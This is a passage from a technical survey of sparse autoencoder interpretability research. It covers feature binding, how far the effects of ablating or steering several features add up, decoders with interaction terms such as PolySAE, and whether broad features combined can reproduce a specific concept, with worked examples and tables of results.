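An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn two features for red, one for each slot, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Either could have a good name and still cover only half of the cases. They could also have different effects. Suppose a model uses the direction v to store whether the current word is toxic, and Av to store whether the previous word was. A probe might detect toxic text through Av, but removing Av would leave the current word's toxicity stored along v. Transformers could plausibly implement slots, because attention copies information between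 tokens through matrices, but the survey has little direct evidence that they create echo features.

A network may not need to put both objects in one activation. In the text "a red square and a blue triangle", the token "square" can hold "red" and the token "triangle" can hold "blue". Later tokens then need only a way to find the right token. Wattenberg and Viégas cite two findings of this kind in language models: a circuit that seems to use a token's position as a pointer, and a part of the activation that works like an identifier, with similar values on tokens that belong together. The identifiers could be arbitrary, as long as different objects get different ones. If so, an SAE might not find a feature for them that a person could name.

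*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that position is only one of three ways in which language models find bound items. For example, a model might read "Ann has the key and Ben has the map" and be asked what Ben has. A positional mechanism uses Ben's place in the second pair to return the second item. A lexical mechanism searches for the pair that contains "Ben". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "map" itself, and fails if that word isn't in the text. The researchers proposed the lexical and reflexive mechanisms to study where the positional one breaks down as the number of pairs grows.

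Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information is present in an image model, DINOv2-Large. Besides its activations for the patches of an image, this model has one for a summary token. Each test image contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes were present still left about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they were paired. The researchers trained probes to identify the objects and calculated how much of that uncertainty each probe removed:

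| Activation | Probe | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply activation values together, so it can respond to the product of a colour signal and a shape signal. It did almost as well when all red objects had to share one set of colour weights and all squares one set of shape weights. If the summary token had a clear direction for each coloured shape, the linear probe should have done much better. Like the linear probe, an SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum, but then applies a threshold, so a single feature would probably struggle to pick out "red square" from this token. It could fire when red and square were both present, but it couldn't fire only when they belonged to the same object.

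The probe with access to all the patches did so well because it could focus on the relevant one. When an object was present, the probe's attention was nearly always highest on the patch that contained it. Huang and colleagues note that the model may not use everything their probes can extract. But if binding depends on which patch or token holds a feature, averaging each feature over a whole text, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their probing tests, discards the information about which features belong together.

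## Do the effects of several features add up?

When researchers remove several features that are already active on a text, the combined effect on the model's output is close to the sum of the separate effects, at least in later layers. The combined effect is much harder to predict from the separate effects when researchers add several steering directions.

### Why effects need not add

Changes to features add up in the activation, but the later layers are nonlinear, so their effects on the output may not. Suppose a later unit outputs only the part of its input above 1. If features A and B each contribute 0.8, either one alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.6. If the unit instead outputs its input, capped at 1, each feature alone produces 0.8 and the two together produce 1 instead of 1.6.

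To make the direct effects between features linear on a given prompt, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the model's neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. They also froze two other nonlinear parts: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the denominators used to rescale activations. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate further away.

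The same mathematics suggests that small changes should come closer to adding up. Let f be the output as a function of the activation a, and let v₁ and v₂ be two small changes with separate effects Δ₁ and Δ₂. Then

f(a + v₁ + v₂) − f(a) ≈ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + v₁ᵀHv₂

where H describes how f curves near a. Halving both changes roughly halves each separate effect but divides the interaction, v₁ᵀHv₂, by four.

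### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much interaction remains in practice. For each prompt, they selected the 16 features with the highest values at one layer and token. They kept some of these features' contributions, subtracted the rest, and left everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. If S is the set of features they kept, the model continues from

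a(S) = a − Σ zᵢdᵢ, with the sum over the selected features not in S

Keeping all 16 gives back the original activation. For each set, they recorded one number, g(S), such as the model's score for the correct form of a verb minus its score for the wrong form. They then looked for the additive model that best predicts this number:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, with the sum over the features in S

The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variance in g(S) that this model leaves unexplained. For two features, suppose the outputs are 0 with neither feature, 1 with A, 2 with B and 4 with both:

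| Features kept | Output | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

The interaction is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1. The outputs have a variance of 2.1875 and the average squared error is 0.0625, so the residual is 0.0625/2.1875, or about 3%.

A particular prediction can be well off even when the residual is small. Measuring the effects of A and B separately, starting from neither, and adding them gives a prediction of 3 for A and B together, a quarter below the true value of 4. The best additive model comes closer because it averages each feature's effect over cases with and without the other. The residual is therefore a more lenient test than the equation Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂, which uses a single starting point.

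Ma and colleagues proved that if each feature has an independent 50% chance of being kept, the residual consists entirely of interactions:

residual = Σ (1/4)^|B| · (average interaction in B)² / variance

The sum covers every group B of two or more features, and |B| is the number of features in the group. For a pair, the factor is 1/16, which gives the 0.0625 in the example. The average is over all choices of the remaining features. If two features reinforce each other in half of those choices and interfere equally in the other half, the pair's term is zero and the interaction appears in the terms for larger groups.

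They also proved a limit on how badly the additive model can misrank combinations. If it puts two combinations in the wrong order, its error on the difference between their outputs is at least as large as the difference itself. So the share of the total squared difference between combinations that comes from wrongly ordered pairs is at most the residual. A model with a residual of 3% can misorder many pairs with similar outputs, but few with very different ones.

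### Removing features that are already active

Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. They studied six behaviours in three models, using layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through. These are the median residuals over 1,000 prompts:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
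|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun in a biography | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Working out which of two people receives something | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Judging which number is greater | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The features' separate effects, added together, explain at least 91% of the variance in all 18 settings. The true unexplained share is probably slightly lower than estimated, because the estimates include some error from fitting the model to a limited sample.

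Adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers used the model to pick the subset with the highest output, the average shortfall fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of outputs. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms gave worse rankings in all 18 settings, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more terms.

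Measuring the effects of pairs takes a lot of data, though. The additive model has 17 coefficients for each prompt, and the pairwise model has 137. When fitted on 160 subsets instead of 256, the pairwise model ranked combinations better than the additive model in only nine of the 18 settings. If 300 features were active on a token, there would be 44,850 pairs.

### Is this a property of the features?

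Nearly additive effects could mean that the SAE has found good units, or that the rest of the model responds almost linearly to any small set of changes. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues blended the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that span the same space and have the same sum. With three contributions δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, for example, the new vectors could be

⅔δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ − ⅓δ₃, −⅓δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ + ⅔δ₃, ⅔δ₁ − ⅓δ₂ + ⅔δ₃

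They then removed subsets of these blends and measured the residual again. In all 18 settings, the SAE's own features had a lower median residual than the blends. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 with the features and 0.120 with the blends. For comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

The blends' residuals ranged from 2% to 18%, so even arbitrary directions were fairly additive at these layers. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The comparison may also favour the features because removing a blend may produce activations that are unusual for the model, which could make its response less linear. For example, removing the first blend above leaves δ₃ at 4/3 of its original size, and other removals can make a contribution negative. The control uses only random blends, so it doesn't show that SAE features are more additive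 than other meaningful directions.

An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have features whose effects add up better. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the additive model tended to predict changes in the wrong direction more often on prompts with higher additivity residuals (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these mistakes (correlations of −0.11 to −0.01).

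### Earlier layers and larger groups

Effects were usually less additive in earlier layers. On the name-repetition task, Mistral's residual was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24, and GPT-2 Small's was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. On the number-comparison task, the residuals about halfway through Gemma-3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B were 14% and 13%. The residual usually fell with depth for random blends too, so part of the decline comes from having fewer layers left to run. On the name-repetition task, Llama's residual instead rose with depth, from 20% to 26%.

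This matters because many steering experiments, including the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, change a middle layer. The small residuals in the table come from later in the network, where less computation remains to create interactions.

In Gemma-3 1B, the residual also grew when more features were selected. Going from six features to 20 raised it from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers and from 2.1% to 3.2% for repeating a name. Results for 16 features may therefore understate the interaction among all the features active on a token.

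### Two kinds of failure when removing features

Other ablation studies looked at features chosen because they are related. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells instead of text. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. Among 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger.

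These ratios use a different scale from the residuals for language models, so they can seem much worse even when the effects are similarly additive. For example, if two equally strong features have a joint effect of 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, the additivity residual is about 6%, which is within the range Ma and colleagues found.

The combined effect of removing two features can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found this in some layers of Gemma 2 2B when they removed the directions of the two features most specific to French and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French text. The effects on Spanish and Japanese were roughly additive.

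Two simple cases show what could cause each result. In both, the output is 1 when both features are present:

| The output requires | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either feature alone is enough to produce the output, each can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. The French results fit this pattern. If the output requires both features, removing either one does all the damage, so removing both does less damage than the sum.

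Kendiukhov instead interprets the smaller joint effects in Geneformer as redundancy and concludes that the model has no units that need several features at once. This doesn't follow, because a unit that needs both features would also produce a joint effect smaller than the sum (second row of the table). Redundant features can do so too if removing each one disrupts the same later process, so the ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations.

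### Adding steering directions

Ma and colleagues also tested adding combinations of features to the model. They used 16 steering features published for Llama 3.1 8B in *CorrSteer* (2025), which selects features whose activity correlates with success on a task, in this case MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The features' labels don't clearly relate to answering such questions. One refers to timestamps and another to time management and motivation.

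Each feature's direction had a fixed strength and its own layer, between layers 12 and 30. The researchers tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. They used half the combinations to fit the models and half to test them:

| | Separate effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 64% | 39% |
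| Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Ordering error | 14% | 6% |

Accounting for pairs of features helped much more here than in the removal experiments, but still left much of the result unexplained. Separate effects left 22% of the variance unexplained in engineering and 91% in physics. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics, accounting for pairs made the held-out predictions less accurate by this measure, probably because there were too many coefficients to estimate reliably. In a smaller experiment with 384 combinations of 16 features, separate effects left 78% of the overall variance unexplained, so the 64% from the larger experiment is only a rough estimate.

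### Why the two experiments differ

One likely reason is that adding directions moves the activation further from its usual range. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the log-odds of a target concept in two language models as they increased the steering strength. The log-odds rose in roughly a straight line at first, then levelled off. The probability of a coherent, relevant answer was usually highest with little or no steering. They suggest that ordinary activations occupy a limited region, and that the later layers become unreliable when steering pushes an activation outside it.

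Once the response has started to level off, a second direction that pushes the same way has less effect than it would alone. Removing active features may avoid some of this, because each combination lies between the model's original activation and the same activation with the 16 strongest contributions removed. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as the small-change calculation predicts.

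Overlapping directions can also make a combination too strong or too weak. *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.46 between steering vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone. Adding the first two pushes the activation further along their shared direction, while the second two partly cancel. The effects would still add up if the model responded linearly, but the overlap can push the activation into the range where the response levels off.

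The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to adding or removing. In the removal experiment, all the changes were at one layer and token, while in the steering experiment they were spread over 16 layers, so later changes acted on activations that earlier ones had altered.

The experiments also measured behaviour differently. The removal experiment used the model's scores for words, while the steering experiment used accuracy, which changes only when a different option gets the highest score. Suppose the correct option trails the top one by 1.5 points, and each of two directions narrows the gap by 1. Neither direction alone changes the answer, but together they do, even though their effects on the score add exactly. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out these jumps but doesn't necessarily remove them. If most combinations had little effect on accuracy, a few such jumps could make up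 much of the variance.

The 64% therefore can't be attributed entirely to adding features rather than removing them. Adding the same directions at one layer and measuring the scores of the answer options would separate these causes. Whatever the cause, testing each direction separately is a poor guide for anyone choosing a combination of published directions by accuracy.

### What the removal experiment leaves open

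Ma and colleagues fitted a separate model for each prompt. A low residual means that a feature's effect is fairly stable when other features change on that prompt, but an effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines this possibility and cites earlier work in which steering effects varied between inputs and sometimes went against the intended direction.

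The residual also depends on which output is measured. Features could have additive effects on the choice between "is" and "are" but interact in their effects on the rest of the sentence. The researchers changed only the strongest features, so they didn't measure interactions with weaker features, which can also matter. The strongest features on a token also may not be the ones a person would combine to make a concept.

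### Putting interactions into the decoder

Some newer SAE designs add terms for combinations of features to the decoder's sum. These terms describe interactions between features in the activation produced by earlier layers. How later layers use that activation still has to be measured separately.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tried to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from its feature values. The SAE had 50,000 features and was trained on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. The predictor had a linear part and a part based on products of pairs of features. The two parts together reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. A linear correction only changes what each feature adds, so most of the improvement didn't require interactions between features.

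When Claflin trained the SAE and both parts together, interactions again added little to the linear part. The linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. The pair part alone reduced it by 8.6%, so much of what it captured must overlap with the linear part.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add products of two and three features to the decoder:

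â = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here bᵢⱼ is the direction that features i and j add when both are active, and cᵢⱼₖ is the equivalent for three features. For example, "star" and "coffee" could together add a direction for Starbucks. Without such a term, an SAE must either have a separate Starbucks feature or represent the company as a mixture of stars and coffee.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. For GPT-2 Small, PolySAE handles pairs by compressing the feature values into 64 weighted sums, squaring each sum and multiplying it by a learned direction. Squaring a sum produces products of two feature values, zᵢzⱼ, so all the pairs share the same 64 directions. PolySAE uses a similar method for groups of three, and the pair and triple terms together add only about 3% to the SAE's parameters. The squares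 also include zᵢ², so a single feature's contribution can change out of proportion to its strength. Some of the benefit could come from this effect instead of from combining features.

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE versions of three SAE designs on four language models. They then tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in six datasets. Averaging their results over the three designs gives these F1 scores:

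| Language model | Ordinary SAEs | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5% | 67.8% |

On GPT-2, using five features instead of one raised the score by about 14 points for ordinary SAEs but only seven for PolySAE, so PolySAE's best feature contained more of the information about a concept. This is some evidence that features can be more complete when the decoder has another way to represent combinations. But the improvement was smaller for each larger model, and the largest model tested had only about two billion parameters. Differences in the layers and training text could also contribute to this trend.

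The extra terms didn't generally improve reconstruction. The error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. So the benefit seems to come from dividing the activation into features differently rather than from recovering more of it.

Koromilas and colleagues also examined whether the interactions are meaningful. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features fired together, with a correlation of 0.06. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's features, but some of that difference is expected, because features that are usually zero can have a large covariance only if they sometimes fire together. A language model also scored 70,000 PolySAE pairs on how well they matched the combined meaning of their two features. 12% scored above 0.9, so many pairs make sense as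 combinations, but most didn't reach that standard.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder that multiplies the activation's own dimensions, whereas PolySAE multiplies features that the encoder has already found. Its units therefore respond to patterns in which those dimensions vary together. This may suit concepts that occupy a curve or surface, but it loses the simplicity of having each unit detect one direction.

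Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 by adding the ordinary directions of two PolySAE features, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the interaction direction bᵢⱼ. For 21 of 27 concepts, pairs from PolySAE moved the model towards the intended combination more than pairs from an ordinary SAE did. This suggests that training with interaction terms can produce feature directions that work better when added, but the test doesn't show whether the learned interactions themselves affect behaviour.

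## Can several broad features, clamped together, stand in for a specific one?

Templeton and colleagues suggested that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City, but did not test this. One could test it by clamping the broad features to high values, separately doing the same with a feature for the city itself, and comparing how the model behaves. No published experiment seems to have made that comparison. The closest ones show that a combination of features can push a model towards a subject, but it is not always the intended subject, and the text is sometimes incoherent.

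### Specifying a concept and producing it

The conjecture is about reading activations. If a text mentions New York City and both broad features fire, a person who sees those features and knows some geography can work out which city the text is about. The model's later layers don't have to rely on the two broad features, because the activation also contains whatever else the model represents about the city, in other features and in the reconstruction error.

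Clamping the same features on a text about something else adds only "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The model will act as though the text were about New York City only if its later layers can identify the city that fits both descriptions, as they would if a prompt asked for that city in words.

Templeton and colleagues describe a case where a model seems to combine broad features in this way. Claude 3 Sonnet had to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The researchers ablated each active feature and measured how this changed the score for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. "California" and "capitals" together identify Sacramento, much as the two features in the conjecture identify New York City.

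But the prompt already called for a state capital, and ablating a feature only shows that the model used it on that prompt. Clamping "California" and "capitals" on an unrelated text might not produce Sacramento. The relevant features also depend on the task. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked.

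### How close can a mixture get?

Suppose the specific feature's decoder direction d has length 1 and equals

d = 0.6a + 0.6b + r

Here a and b are the directions of two broad features, also of length 1, and r is the remainder. If a, b and r are at right angles to each other, the squared lengths of 0.6a, 0.6b and r add up to 1, so ‖r‖² = 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. The best mixture of the broad features, 0.6a + 0.6b, captures 72% of the squared length of d, and its cosine similarity with d is √0.72, or about 0.85.

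Even at a similarity of 0.85, the mixture lacks the remainder, which may be what makes the concept specific. Buffalo is also a large city in New York state and not a capital, so its direction might be 0.6a + 0.6b + r′, with a different remainder r′ at right angles to the rest. The two cities then have a similarity of 0.72 to each other. The mixture has a higher similarity, 0.85, to each city, but because the two values are equal, it doesn't distinguish one from the other.

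A simple model shows how this could affect the output. Suppose the language model scores each place by how well the added direction matches the place's own direction. Albany is in New York state but is a capital, so it shares only b, with a weight of 0.6. The scores are:

| Direction added, scaled to length 1 | New York City | Buffalo | Albany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific feature | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
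| Best mixture | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

A language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. Suppose the steering strength multiplies these scores by 10, and the candidates are New York City, Buffalo and 50 places that, like Albany, share only one of the broad directions. New York City then has a probability of 87% with the specific feature and 37% with the mixture. Without Buffalo, those probabilities rise to 92% and 58%. A mixture should therefore work best when few other concepts share all of its parts.

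A real model might do better than this, because its later layers could retrieve the best-known city that fits. It might also do worse, because the remainder can be larger than in this example, as it typically was when Leask and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 features.

### Strength, overlap and unwanted associations

To match the specific feature at strength s, the broad features in the example should each be clamped at 0.6s. Clamping both at s gives s(a + b), which contains 67% more of each broad concept than the specific feature would add. It is also 41% longer than the specific feature's contribution, and large changes tend to make a model less capable. Turning the broad features up further does not supply the part of the specific feature that they lack.

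Overlap between the broad directions makes their strengths harder to choose. Suppose a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to each other, while d still has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. Because a and b now contribute partly the same thing, the best weights fall from 0.6 to 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, and the mixture captures 51% of the squared length of d instead of 72%. Keeping the weights at 0.6 would add a vector 40% too long. The strengths have to be fitted jointly, because each feature's similarity to the target is a poor guide on its own.

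Each broad feature also has its own associations. "In New York state" might make the model more likely to mention Albany or Niagara Falls, and "large non-capital city" might do the same for Los Angeles or Istanbul. Adding the two directions favours places that meet both conditions, but it also raises the scores of places that meet only one, which the phrase "a large city in New York state" would exclude.

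A combination can also spill over onto features that nobody chose. If feature directions are random in n dimensions, the sum of k features at strength 1 has a typical overlap of √(k/n) with any unrelated direction. For two features in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, this is about 0.05, and it grows in proportion to the steering strength. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that thresholds worsen this because they cut off negative overlaps but let positive ones through, so the errors no longer cancel. In Zhou's experiments, spillover began sooner with features for visual attributes, such as colour and shape, than the theory predicts for random directions. Zhou measured overlaps between directions, not changes in a model's output, and the theory concerns large numbers of features, so the paper is only weak evidence about combinations of two or three.

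### Two features and a compound concept

In the closest experiment to a direct test, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small with pairs of features. They chose 27 pairs, each with target words related to the combination, and wrote 12 prompts per pair in which a target could plausibly come next. They added the sum of the two decoder directions at every token and recorded where the target ranked among the model's predictions for the next word. With PolySAE, which adds interaction terms to the decoder, steering raised the target's rank on 230 of the 324 prompts and lowered it on three. Pairs from an ordinary SAE often left the output unchanged.

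In one example, GPT-2 had to name a controversial cross-border pipeline project. Without steering, it gave a trade agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Steering with PolySAE's features for Canada and oil produced the target, Keystone XL, while steering with the corresponding features from an ordinary SAE produced Trans Mountain. But Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so "Canada" and "oil" fit both answers, just as the two broad features in the conjecture fit both New York City and Buffalo.

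The prompts also influenced the results. After "The university hired new", PolySAE's features for the ending "-ers" and for administration led the model to write "faculty members" instead of "security guards". "Faculty" was the target, although "administrators" would be a more natural combination of the two features. Results like this show that a pair of features can make a related word more likely where it already fits, but producing a specific concept in an unrelated text is harder.

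Koromilas and colleagues also estimated a direction for each compound concept by taking the average activation on 20 sentences that contained the concept and subtracting the average on 20 that did not. The sum of the two features had an average cosine similarity to this direction of 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. Both are far above the roughly 0.04 typical of a random direction in this space, but a similarity of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the direction's squared length. The true similarity may be somewhat higher, because 40 sentences give a noisy estimate and the researchers weighted the two features equally instead of fitting the weights.

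They did not compare the pairs with a dedicated feature for each compound concept, such as one for Keystone XL, so the results do not show how much of a dedicated feature's effect a pair can reproduce.

### Three features for one style of answer

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared changing several features with changing one, while controlling for the size of the change. They began with the tendency of small chat models to use words such as "consciousness" and "existence" when asked open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them. Qwen3-1.7B used at least one of eight such words in 82% of its answers to these questions, compared with 0.3% of its answers about recipes and vehicles.

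The researchers chose three features linked to this habit, whose top examples concerned the philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. They added these features' directions while the model explained how to make tomato soup, how a car engine works and how to change a tyre:

| Features added | Length of the added vector | Answers with the philosophical vocabulary |
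|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind, at 500 | 500 | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| Philosophy of mind, at 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |
| All three, at 500 each | about 955 | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |

The combination at 500 did better than the single feature at 1,000, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This comparison is fairer than setting both to 500, because at the same setting the combination changes the activation almost twice as much. With both at 500, only the combination appears to work.

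In both cases, however, the text had largely broken down. Word variety fell to 35% of its normal level with all three features and to 39% with the single feature at 1,000. The steering added philosophical words to the answers but did not produce coherent philosophical recipes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single feature for a similar habit put its vocabulary into 50–80% of unrelated answers, and 83% of the answers stayed varied and free of repeated phrases.

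The experiment also differs from the New York City conjecture because its three features were all linked to the same style of answer. Any one of eight words counted as a success. The result shows that related features can reinforce one another, but the conjecture requires features to combine into a concept that none of them represents alone.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then subtracted the three directions. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but lost its content, with codes such as "Vc. 100+" where quantities or instructions should have been. A strict automatic check for such placeholders gave these results:

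| Directions subtracted | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three chosen features | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy of mind alone, with a similar change to the activation | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| A random direction, with a similar change to the activation | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 (0%) |

They conclude that the model needs the three features jointly, but no single one of them, to fill its answers with sensible content. The size of the change alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because the other sets of three, used as controls, damaged the text mostly by making the model repeat itself. The difference between subtracting three features and subtracting one is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. "Needs" is also a strong word, because about 90% of answers passed the placeholder check with all three directions subtracted.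 And as in the attempts to remove biological knowledge, subtracting a large amount may add the opposite of a feature instead of just removing it.

Results from the other models also show why the size of the change matters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from Llama 3.1 8B, 20.8% of its answers to unrelated questions degenerated, compared with none when they subtracted one feature at the same setting. When they matched the total size of the change, 12.5% degenerated with the single feature, but there were too few answers to distinguish this from 20.8%. When they added features instead, the combination reduced the variety of words to 42% of normal, compared with 79% for a single feature at the matched size. Combining features may therefore make the text less coherent even when the total change is no larger.

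### When strength changes the kind of effect

The strengths of several broad features are harder to fit when turning a feature up doesn't just produce more of the same thing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an example in Gemma-2-2B, where they studied a feature whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. Pushing the model moderately against this feature's direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, but it also raised the share written in a collective voice, with phrases such as "we could say", from 6% to 100%. The answers were about as varied as normal, so this was a coherent change of style.

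The results for Qwen's disclaimer feature were less clear. Disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers without steering, in 34% when the researchers turned the feature up to 500, and in none at 1,000. At 500, a contemplative voice replaced them, but only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied. Turning up another Qwen feature mostly just produced more philosophical vocabulary. A third seemed to change its effect at high strength, but only because the text had broken down.

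An automatic search through 50 Qwen features found no other clear case. The text was already repetitive at the strengths where a change of style might have appeared, so the search doesn't show how common such changes are. A broad feature that behaves well when tested alone at full strength may behave differently at 60% of that strength, so the test has to use the strength the feature will have in the mixture.

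### Methods that steer with many features

Several steering methods combine features, usually to improve a general behaviour rather than to produce a specific concept. The experiment with CorrSteer's features suggests that choosing a good combination requires testing combinations, not just single features. In a related experiment on five benchmarks, Ma and colleagues chose combinations using fitted models of feature effects. The combinations they chose using models with pairwise interactions gave the correct answer a higher probability than those they chose using models with only separate effects.

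In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied a common method that ranks features by how much they differ between examples with and without a desired behaviour, then steers with the top k. They tried between 100 and 1,500 features on tasks such as making text more positive or less toxic. As they added features, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 with features drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100.

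They attribute this partly to feature splitting, because some split features may rank low even though they steer well. Their method therefore starts with high-ranking features and adds the features whose directions are most similar to them, giving less weight to less similar ones. It improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, across two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, though by less than two percentage points in most. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%.

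This is close to the reverse of the New York City conjecture, because it rebuilds a broad behaviour from narrower features. Many features can each make a text a little more positive, and missing a few does little harm. But features meant to specify New York City must together exclude every other city.

It is also possible to add several features at once to a text embedding, a vector that summarises a whole passage. Adding features for historical commentary, baking and seafaring to the embedding of a passage about research software can turn it into a sentence about shipwrecks and cake decorations. All three subjects appear, but they remain separate instead of forming a narrower concept, and little of the original meaning is left.

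### A direct test

A direct test should start with specific features that steer the model well on their own, since a mixture can't reproduce an effect that the specific feature doesn't have. The targets should include intersections of general concepts, such as a colour with a shape, and names, such as New York City, because the remainder probably matters more for names. Each target also needs close rivals. For New York City, these could be Buffalo, which shares both broad descriptions, and Albany and Los Angeles, which each share one.

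The SAE has to contain both the broad features and the specific one, so a Matryoshka SAE is a reasonable choice. The researchers could choose two to four broad features for each target in two ways. They could find the features whose directions have a weighted sum closest to the target's direction. Or a person could choose features by name without seeing their directions, which would show whether the names are good enough for practical use. Both methods should exclude features that fire mainly on the target, because those would just duplicate the specific feature.

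Choosing the features that fire most strongly on texts about the target would be less reliable. In the Kobe Bryant example, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the top ten when Templeton and colleagues ranked features by attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect on the answer.

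The researchers should fit the strengths on one set of prompts and test them on another. Every condition should add a vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens, and they should check that it changes the activation's length and direction by similar amounts. They should also repeat the test at several lengths, in case the effects change with strength. The main conditions would be:

| Direction added | Purpose |
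|---|---|
| The specific feature | Sets the standard that the mixture has to match |
| The fitted mixture of broad features | Tests whether the mixture can stand in for the specific feature |
| Each broad feature alone | Shows whether combining them adds anything |
| The remainder alone | Shows how much of the effect comes from what the broad features lack |
| A mixture of random features | Shows what any change of this size would do |

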